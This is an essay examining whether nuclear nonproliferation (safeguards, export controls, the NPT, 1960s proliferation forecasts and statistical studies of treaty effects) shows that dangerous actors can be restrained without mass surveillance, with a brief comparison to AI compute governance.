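# Nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent for restraining dangerous actors without mass surveillance

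## The claim, and how nuclear weapons are controlled

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states, or any private group, from getting nuclear weapons. It began soon after the first bombs in 1945. Today it relies on an inspectorate in Vienna, export licensing, a good deal of spying, and a treaty that almost every state has joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

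Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons mainly by monitoring materials, equipment and buildings. They also monitor a small number of people, such as weapons scientists and brokers who trade in sensitive parts. Some writers on AI conclude from this record that a society can restrain those who would misuse a dangerous technology without resorting to mass surveillance. Mass surveillance here means routine monitoring of whole populations, as opposed to monitoring of named sites, goods or suspects. Others reply that the nuclear case depended on peculiarities of uranium and plutonium, and that governments would have much worse options for controlling a technology that lacked them.

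### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known account of those worse options in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as grey, and he attributes this to luck. To show how lucky we were, he asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

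Bostrom starts the story in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard wants to keep the idea secret, but he cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread it. If the US government then bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, students forced out of their departments try to guess the danger, some correctly, and scientists abroad discover it on their own. Confiscating the ingredients also fails, because metal is everywhere and bits of glass would remain for years. Bombs start destroying cities. In what he calls the optimistic version, governments respond with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb any more.

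Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. He calls these people the apocalyptic residual, and in a population of eight billion there would be more than 8,000 of them. They do little harm of this kind while none of them can get a bomb. If all of them could, threats of punishment would be useless, since these are by definition the people whom punishment does not deter. Changing minds would hardly help either. Bostrom reckons that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows beforehand whether a new weapon would need hundreds of willing users to devastate civilisation or just one.

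The remaining option is to catch people while they prepare. His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and an officer looks at anything suspicious. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The system would also have to exist in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react.

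Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He declines to judge whether surveillance on this scale would be worth its dangers, including the help it would give despots. He also lists milder, targeted measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories, which he says would protect against only some black balls.

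Bostrom accepts the nuclear record and gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for it, so the record does not refute his argument. He thinks restricting materials is a great way to deal with some threats, but that it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. He and the people who cite nonproliferation as a hopeful precedent disagree about how many future technologies will have an ingredient as scarce as plutonium.

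The precedent has a second limit, which its supporters mention less often. Nonproliferation has been aimed mostly at governments, of which there are fewer than two hundred, while the panopticon is aimed at billions of individuals. If weapons material is scarce enough that only states can produce it, watching states and guarding their stocks is enough to stop most individuals too. Bostrom also considers intermediate cases. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities might survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be far more dangerous than now.

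His critics have questioned whether the world is moving towards easy nukes. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming steadily more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that writers in this tradition assume dangerous technologies are close to unstoppable and so rarely ask how to stop one. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried it as a weapon in Vietnam, and a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed it. This is only one case, and armies may have lost little by giving it up. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments plainly wanted them.

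### Why the material is the bottleneck

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The basic physics has been public for decades, but the material is hard to get. It does not occur in nature in usable form, no legitimate supplier will sell it to a would-be bomb-maker, and producing it takes an industrial plant and, usually, years.

One way to produce fissile material is to enrich uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. The other way is to run a reactor, which turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both methods have civil uses, which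 causes most of the difficulty in controlling them. A country that builds an enrichment plant for reactor fuel can already be a good part of the way to a bomb. Specialists use the term nuclear latency for the ability to make fissile material without having built a weapon.

The material needed for a nuclear weapon could fit in a car. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material and facilities, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the making of one weapon: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The plants that produce such amounts are much larger, which gives monitors something to look for. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) points out that the materials also have unique, measurable signatures and that routine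 inspections can detect the tiniest amounts. But the article overstates the effect of controlling access when it concludes that this physically prevents a forbidden state from getting the materials, since several states have built their own plants.

The bottleneck may not last. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because he thinks any method that uses less energy or a smaller site weakens the barrier. On this view, the world's safety depends partly on enrichment remaining expensive, which no treaty guarantees.

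### Five instruments

Around the bottleneck governments have built five instruments, and the watchers and the things they watch differ from one to the next.

A treaty puts a state's promises on record, and other governments then watch what the state signs, what it declares and whether it moves to leave.

Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras, sampling and inspections that the IAEA uses to monitor declared nuclear material and the plants that hold it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the core of the system is that each state reports the amount and location of all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the reports by measuring on site, verifying the layout of buildings and keeping facilities under surveillance. They aim to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. In states that have accepted an Additional Protocol,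 an agreement based on a 1997 model text, inspectors may also look for undeclared activity.

Under export controls, licensing and customs officers watch the trade in reactors, enrichment equipment and the specialised parts that go into them.

Intelligence services look for what a state hides, especially undeclared facilities, which are sites it should have reported to inspectors but did not. They use informants, intercepted messages and national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Private researchers now also do open-source analysis, using commercial satellite images, permits, trade data and other public material.

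The last instrument is diplomacy backed by sanctions or force. Governments put pressure on a suspect state and watch whether it stops work, admits inspectors or carries on.

None of these requires a government to monitor its whole population. Safeguards and export controls fit the claim best. Intelligence fits it least well, because agencies that intercept messages do not always limit themselves to a short list of suspects, and a fair test of the claim has to account for that.

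### The bargain and its members

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the central legal agreement for controlling nuclear weapons. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026), members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commit to pursuing disarmament. The bargain is unequal on its face, but its defenders have always said that the inequality was temporary.

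By the count in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, all but ten states have bound themselves by treaty not to acquire the weapons. Five of the ten are the recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the other five belong to no such treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan, of which only the last has no nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states, which Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) also lists, are these:

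| State | First test or presumed weapon | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state; joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state; joined in 1992 |
| Israel | About 1967 (presumed; no acknowledged test) | Never joined |
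| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

The dates mark different kinds of events. India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful and tested declared weapons only in 1998. Pakistan could probably have built a bomb about a decade before it tested one. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The table also leaves out South Africa, which built a few weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty.

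Every five years the members meet to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 1995 meeting extended the treaty indefinitely, and the 2000 and 2010 meetings produced long lists of agreed steps. The members have not agreed on a document since. In 2015 the United States blocked one over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia blocked another over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops occupied.

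The 2026 conference ended the same way on 22 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the eight-page draft forward. Much of the dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused to accept it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Geo News reported that negotiators had already cut much else, including any concern about North Korea's programme and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Those two countries held about 90 per cent of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and New START had limited their arsenals until it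 expired in February 2026.

Observers differ on how much the three failures have in common. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue each time. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the latest failure as worse, because Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, whereas this time several countries were ready to, and the five nuclear-weapon states were divided among themselves. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda calls the treaty "not broken, but bent", which seems about right. States are still bound by their promises when a conference ends without a document, and the inspectors keep their legal powers. But the failures damage the bargain, since states that gave up the weapons see little sign of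 the disarmament they were offered in exchange.

### Three separate questions

People who cite the nuclear record, for or against, tend to treat three questions as one: whether the spread of nuclear weapons stayed limited, whether the five instruments limited it, and whether those instruments would work on AI. Answering yes to one of these questions does not establish that the answer to the next is also yes.

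Nine of the world's more than 190 states have nuclear weapons. Judging whether that is limited spread requires a comparison, such as how many nuclear-armed states informed people expected, or how many countries could have built a bomb had they tried. The count also leaves out how many warheads each state keeps.

It is harder to tell whether the instruments deserve the credit. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* likens the early NPT to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. The treaty had no effective verification, it was due to run for only 25 years, and the states that stayed out included France, China and six countries with active weapons programmes: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. If few states built weapons even in those years, something besides the treaty was holding the others back. One possible reason is that many capable states did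 not much want the bomb. The scarcity of fissile material makes the question harder still, because it slows a weapons programme whether or not anyone is monitoring it, and it also makes monitoring practical. Restraint could therefore be due to the scarcity itself or to the monitoring it allows. The most informative cases will be those in which a state wanted a weapon and had the means to build one, and someone caught or stopped it in time.

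Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes their suggestion and rejects it, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Chatham House's 2023 article makes the same objection and adds that AI is essentially software. Defenders of the comparison treat compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, as the scarce ingredient. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Chips are physical objects, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium.

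## Forecasts of the 1960s compared with what happened

Whether nine nuclear-armed states is a small number depends on how many such states people expected. Writers usually compare it with a remark by President John F. Kennedy in March 1963, which they quote as a forecast of up to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Some omit a condition that Kennedy attached. Three months after his remark, US intelligence agencies concluded in a secret estimate that nuclear weapons would not spread widely within ten years.

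### What the forecasters claimed

In *The President's News Conference*, a reporter asked Kennedy (1963) whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban after years of failed talks in Geneva. Kennedy answered that he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20. He then said that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. These totals include the four states that had already tested. Kennedy named no candidates. He argued that a test ban was worth pursuing because a country could test 10 or 15 times and have a bomb two or three times as powerful as those dropped on Japan.

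Kennedy had used similar numbers before. In a debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960, he spoke in passing of China's potential to become a nuclear power along with 10 to 20 other nations, according to *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf's (2009) history of such forecasts for the Brookings Institution.

On 12 February 1963, five weeks before the news conference, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent Kennedy a memorandum on the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban. By Yusuf's account, McNamara wrote that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade, and that many more might follow because the cost of making the weapons would fall by a factor of two to five. He rated the motivation of the eight as high for China, moderate to high for Israel, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for Sweden, India, Australia, Japan and South Africa.

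American intelligence agencies set out their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. In 1957, according to Yusuf, they judged that Canada, France and Sweden could produce nuclear weapons within ten years using only their own resources, and that Japan would probably start a programme and pursue it slowly. In 1960 they estimated that Sweden could produce weapons in seven to eight years and West Germany in six to eight, and added a longer list of countries that would have the means but showed no interest.

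The most detailed estimate of the period is the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, dated 28 June 1963, which the agency released again in March 2026 with fewer deletions. The analysts judged that eight countries besides France had the physical and financial resources to build a usable nuclear force within ten years: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. They estimated how long seven of these countries would need to produce a first device after deciding to build one, from one or two years for Canada to five or six for Italy and Japan. They put the cost of a minimal programme, producing one or two small bombs a year, at $140–180 million up to the first explosion.

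Of the eight countries, only China had started work on a weapon, and the analysts thought it would probably test one in late 1964 or later. They thought Israel would probably try to produce a weapon within several years unless outside pressure deterred it. The other six had kept to peaceful work, and the analysts expected most of them to continue, for reasons such as public feeling in Japan and Canada and Nehru's leadership in India, though they were unsure about Sweden. They expected no widespread proliferation for ten years but warned that several countries would come close enough to build a weapon quickly if the restraints on them failed.

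China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The following January the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, ten advisers under the former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, told President Johnson that the world was nearing "a point of no return". The committee did not estimate how many countries would get the bomb, but it thought that nuclear power programmes were spreading the means to make one and that China's test had strengthened the belief that a world leader needs one. It said India and Japan might both be close to deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. If either did, Pakistan, Israel and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) would probably follow, and it would be unrealistic to expect Germany and other European countries to hold back. The committee warned that the number of nuclear states might start to rise within months unless Washington took energetic steps.

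Forecasters outside government were gloomier. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that 32 states might have nuclear weapons by 1995, a figure that Yusuf calls little more than conjecture.

### Who could build and who would

There were six nuclear powers in 1970 and seven in 1975, by the usual dating, which counts Israel from about 1967 and India from its 1974 explosion. Kennedy had feared there would be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Forecasts that named countries can be checked more closely. The table draws on the original documents for the June 1963 estimate and the Gilpatric committee, and on Yusuf for the rest. It includes two lists from outside the main series of forecasts, one that the National Planning Association, an American research group, compiled in 1960 and one from a 1975 CIA study.

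| Forecast | Claim | Named, and built weapons | Named, and did not | Built weapons, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries could build within 5 years | China, France, India | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa (listed in a lower group) |
| McNamara, February 1963 | At least 8 new powers might emerge within 10 years | China, India, Israel, South Africa | Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | North Korea, Pakistan |
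| Intelligence estimate, June 1963 | 8 countries could build within 10 years | China, India, Israel | Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| The same estimate | China would build, and Israel probably would | China, Israel | None | India, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa (all after the 10 years) |
| Gilpatric committee, January 1965 | India or Japan might set off a chain reaction | India, Israel, Pakistan | Egypt, Japan, West Germany | North Korea, South Africa |
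| CIA study, 1975 | 10 more countries had the potential and the incentive | Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | North Korea |

The two rows for June 1963 come from the same analysts, working from the same information. Their list of eight countries that could build nuclear weapons looks alarming, but five of the eight never built them. Their forecast of which countries would build them was right for the whole ten years. One correct forecast does not show that their method was reliable, and they had some luck. For example, they expected China to use plutonium, but its first bomb used highly enriched uranium.

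Over sixty years, four of the eight countries on McNamara's list built nuclear weapons, but only China and Israel did so within the decade he was forecasting. He had rated those two countries' motives highest. Yusuf observes that every state that built weapons had first appeared on somebody's list. That is a modest achievement, because the lists were long. He estimates that there would be at least 19 nuclear powers if every leading suspect of those sixty years had built weapons.

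Later writers, including some careful ones, often turn "could" into "would". Yusuf writes that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy's figure included the existing four and was conditional. Yusuf also treats the June 1963 estimate as a repeat of McNamara's forecast, although the analysts named a different set of eight countries and expected most of them not to build nuclear weapons. In his table of predicted first tests, he says American intelligence in 1963 expected an Indian test in 1967 or 1968. He seems to have added the estimate's four to five years "after decision" to 1963, but the analysts thought India was unlikely to make that decision while Nehru was in power.

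### Why the alarm was too high

One reason the forecasts were exaggerated, according to Yusuf, is that forecasters assumed countries able to build a bomb would do so. This explanation fits the independent experts well. The National Planning Association ranked countries by technical and industrial indices. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Canada was already a counterexample. Beaton, in a 1962 book with John Maddox, dated its ability to build a bomb to 1957.

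The explanation fits the officials less well. McNamara rated motives, and the intelligence analysts wrote that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, described the decision to build as a "complex politico-military calculus" and wanted American policy to address the particular factors behind it in each country. But thinking about motives did not guarantee a good forecast. The Gilpatric committee reasoned at length about prestige and fear, yet India did not explode a device until nine years after the committee's report, and Japan never has. Beaton and Maddox, among the few relative optimists, counted India and Israel among the states that had chosen to abstain and would probably continue to.

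A second possibility is that the forecasts frightened governments into adopting policies that kept the number of nuclear-armed states down. For this to be true, the alarm must have led to the policies, and the policies must have stopped states that would otherwise have built weapons.

Some evidence supports the first link. The Gilpatric committee recommended a nonproliferation treaty, a comprehensive test ban, nuclear-free zones, security assurances for India, economic penalties ready for quick use and a stronger IAEA. Six months later, *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* (Hughes, 1965), from the State Department's intelligence bureau, assessed how other governments would receive such a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

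But much of the policy was older than the alarm. Four months before Kennedy's remark, Rusk (1962) asked the White House, in *Agreement on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons*, for permission to approach the Soviets. The committee noted that nonproliferation had been declared American policy since 1945. It drafted a directive to carry out its advice, but the government never formally issued it. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, argues that governments never made stopping the spread an overriding aim, which also counts against the simple explanation that fear produced decisive action.

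The second link is even weaker. By June 1963 the analysts already thought most countries capable of building a bomb were unlikely to do so, for reasons that had little to do with that year's warnings. Some of those reasons did depend on American policy. Japan and West Germany relied on American protection, and the analysts thought German interest in a bomb would rise if that protection came into doubt. So American policy may well have limited the number of nuclear powers without being prompted by the forecasts. The treaty also came too late to explain why Kennedy's first figure, ten nuclear powers in 1970, was too high. Earlier American pressure on individual governments could have contributed.

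Kennedy's defenders can reply that he was warning about what might happen if the test-ban talks failed, not making a prediction. People at the time understood it that way. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, printed the condition in full in April, and in May NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban* said to expect ten nuclear powers "unless the talks succeeded". In *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012), the quotation has an ellipsis in place of the words "unless we are successful". The title of McNamara's memorandum named both cases, with and without a test ban, and the Gilpatric committee's warning was also conditional.

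This establishes what Kennedy meant, but not whether he was right. The talks partly succeeded. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground tests remained legal. The CIA analysts had written that a ban limited to the atmosphere would make a weapons programme harder and more expensive, but that underground testing would still be a road to a bomb, "albeit a bumpy one". Kennedy's warning was wrong if the partial treaty counts as a failure, and untested if it counts as a success.

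In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers have shared a "proliferation paradigm", a picture of the nuclear past and future that shapes how they see new events. This would help explain why forecasters stayed pessimistic after earlier predictions had failed. After India's 1974 explosion, the CIA listed ten more candidates, and Yusuf finds the same gloomy tone in forecasts through to the 2000s. If the 1960s forecasts had merely been warnings that governments heeded, one would expect later forecasters to make more of that success.

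Different records would help separate these explanations. American documents provide fairly good evidence of how officials worded their forecasts and which policies came first. Showing that the forecasts defeated themselves would require papers from the capable countries recording that leaders meant to build a bomb and gave it up under pressure, along with American papers tracing that pressure to the forecasts. Papers showing that leaders never much wanted a bomb would suggest that the forecasters misjudged intent. Historians have reconstructed such decisions for several countries, though unevenly. Nobody can observe the 1970s without the test-ban treaty or the NPT, so historians can check the conditional warnings only indirectly, by comparing similar states with different commitments.

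The alarm of the 1960s was wrong about the number of nuclear states, but the forecasts cannot show why, so they are a poor measure of what nonproliferation achieved. Crediting nonproliferation with the gap between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine assumes that his worst case would otherwise have happened. The June 1963 estimate matched events for the first ten years, since the analysts expected China and probably Israel to build weapons, and those two did. But the analysts also assumed that American protection of Japan and West Germany would continue, so their forecast does not describe a world without nonproliferation policy either.

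## Statistical studies of treaties and technical difficulty

Political scientists have compared countries to find out how far nuclear weapons would have spread without treaties and inspections. Some credit the NPT for the small number of nuclear-armed states, while others think few states have the bomb because building one is harder than it looks.

### How the studies work

Most of these studies use a table in which each row is a country-year, meaning one country in one year, for example Sweden in 1961. Each row records facts such as the country's income, military disputes, alliances and treaty membership, and how far it had progressed towards a bomb. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) distinguishes three stages. A country explores when it looks into building a weapon, pursues when its leaders have decided to build one, and acquires when it has one.

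They analyse the table with hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. A common form is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance, each x is a recorded fact about the country, and each b is a weight that the researcher estimates from the data. For example, if the weight for having a nuclear-armed ally were −0.7 (an invented figure), having such an ally would halve the yearly chance, because exp(−0.7) is about 0.5.

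Singh and Way found that proliferation was associated with economic development, a threatening neighbourhood, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Jo and Gartzke modelled the start of a weapons programme separately from the possession of weapons. Countries with security worries and technical capability were more likely to start programmes. NPT members were less likely to, although Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. Meyer's earlier statistical study, *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), rejected the idea that a country able to build the bomb must eventually do so.

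The main weakness of this research is that it has few cases to study. A table of 150 countries over 50 years has 7,500 rows, but only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, counting South Africa. Another thousand rows for countries that did not build a bomb would add little information about those that did. A researcher's judgement about one or two secret programmes can therefore change the result.

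*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, gives an example of such a judgement. Singh and Way had recorded Argentina as pursuing a weapon from 1978 to 1990, and Yugoslavia as only exploring one. Hymans removes Argentina, because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and reclassifies Yugoslavia as pursuing a weapon, because its president, Tito, ordered one in 1974. Argentina was outside the NPT in those years and Yugoslavia was a member, so the two changes subtract one weapons project from the non-members' total and add one to the members'. Montgomery and Sagan criticised the field on these grounds in 2009. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* that small changes in coding can reverse a study's findings.

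In 2016 Mark Bell tested 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant. He checked whether each result survived when he changed the other variables in the model. He also fitted models to some of the cases and used them to predict the rest. Finally, he tried random forests, a machine-learning method for finding complicated patterns by repeatedly splitting the cases into groups. Few of the variables did much to explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and even fewer improved the predictions.

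Bell's results are a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but they do not show that threats or treaties are unimportant. A treaty could halve the risk of a weapons programme even if nobody could predict which country would start one. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) make the same distinction in *Predicting Proliferation: High Reliability Forecasting Models of Nuclear Proliferation as a Policy and Analytical Aid*, and build a model for prediction because most earlier work had aimed at explanation. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) also used expert opinion, setting its model's parameters by questioning its own specialists and then checking the model against existing data sets. The specialists presumably already knew much of the history in those data sets, so the check was not fully independent.

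### Who joins the treaty

Thirteen statistical studies had examined the NPT by 2016. By CSIS's count, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies are not independent of one another, since researchers in this field often reuse each other's data.

Even a consistent correlation between treaty membership and building fewer weapons would not show that the treaty works, because governments choose whether to join, which creates a selection problem. A government that does not want nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them. If most members were governments of this kind, members would build fewer weapons than nonmembers even if the treaty had no effect.

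CSIS describes other kinds of member, whose behaviour the treaty could affect. A government might want a bomb but join because its allies insist, and then be held back by inspectors and the threat of sanctions. Or a country's leaders might join and their successors regret it, but hesitate to leave because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. All these governments have reason to pose as states that never wanted a weapon, so their public behaviour does not show which kind they are.

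A related set of treaties provides some direct evidence of selection. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States involved in military conflicts or with nuclear-related resources, which have more reason to want a bomb or more means to make one, were less likely to ratify. The zones are separate from the NPT, but a government deciding whether to join either faces much the same choice.

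The ideal test of the NPT's effect would assign membership at random. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to approximate this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, given its circumstances. Then they paired member and non-member country-years with similar measured circumstances and compared the outcomes. According to CSIS, the estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, nearly a sixfold difference.

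The matching accounts only for what researchers can observe. Two countries may have the same income, rivals and alliances, but a leader who privately wants a bomb is likely both to avoid the treaty and to start a programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot measure every such preference. Their tests found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result, but a weaker one could still shrink a sixfold difference to a twofold one. The study is therefore good evidence that the treaty reduces the pursuit of weapons, but much weaker evidence for the size of the reduction.

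CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but says the question may never have a firm answer. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, also takes the favourable view, and his subtitle calls the nonproliferation regime a "surprising success". Supporters also point out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, as CSIS notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. This achievement is real but narrower than it sounds, because it excludes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty before it tested a bomb.

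A treaty that only sorted states by whether they wanted the bomb would still have some use. If most governments with no interest in the bomb join and accept inspections, intelligence agencies can focus more on those that refuse. This is one way nonproliferation can limit the surveillance it requires.

Selection can also hide a policy's success. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions look ineffective because people judge them by the countries that were sanctioned. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, he found that sanctions had failed to stop programmes already under way. He also found that since the late 1970s, when the threat became credible, they had discouraged countries dependent on the United States from starting programmes. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated and had less to lose. If he is right,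 the restraint came partly from American economic power, which nobody else had on the same scale.

A model that allows countries to move backwards as well as forwards through the stages gives a similar result for the nonproliferation regime as a whole. The regime discouraged states from starting programmes, but states that already had one were less likely to give it up. That would make sense if the governments that start despite the rules are the most committed.

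### Technical ability and foreign help

Many more countries have been able to make fissile material than have built weapons. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a data set of every known enrichment and reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012 and found that more than thirty countries had operated at least one. Some plants were laboratory-sized and could not have quickly supplied enough material for a weapon, so the count overstates how many countries were close to one. Still, technical difficulty alone cannot explain why Japan and Germany, which have large enrichment industries, have no nuclear weapons. R. Scott Kemp has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges themselves.

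If technical difficulty helps keep countries from building nuclear weapons, foreign help should make them more likely to succeed. Matthew Kroenig reported in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that countries receiving sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or help with enrichment and reprocessing plants, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation*, published the same year, extended the argument to ordinary civil cooperation such as research reactors and training. In a related study, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that governments provide such help mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies and the enemies of their enemies.

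The causation may also run the other way. In his 2008 thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, so some of the correlation between aid and weapons could reflect ambitions that predated the aid.

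*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) disputes the common view that a civil nuclear programme is a convenient cover for a military one. Miller accepts that nuclear power increases a country's technical capacity to build a bomb. But he argues that it also draws outside attention to any weapons work and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts. On his account, these effects work against each other, so a study that measures only the combined effect may find very little.

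### Why later projects did worse

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer and failed more often than earlier ones, even though the science of the bomb became more widely available with every decade. He counts 17 countries that decided to build nuclear weapons. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's outcome was uncertain when he wrote. Iran still has no nuclear weapon.

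The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If ten successes were distributed at random among 17 projects, the probability of all seven early projects succeeding would be about 1 in 160. Hymans leaves Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland off the list because historians generally judge that they only explored the option. Adding all three as failures would lower the early success rate to seven in ten, still well above the later three in ten.

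The evidence that successful projects slowed down is much weaker, because it comes from only three countries. South Africa took five years, less than the early average. Pakistan took 18 and North Korea 29. Hymans counts North Korea's project as running until its 2009 test because he considers the 2006 test a failure.

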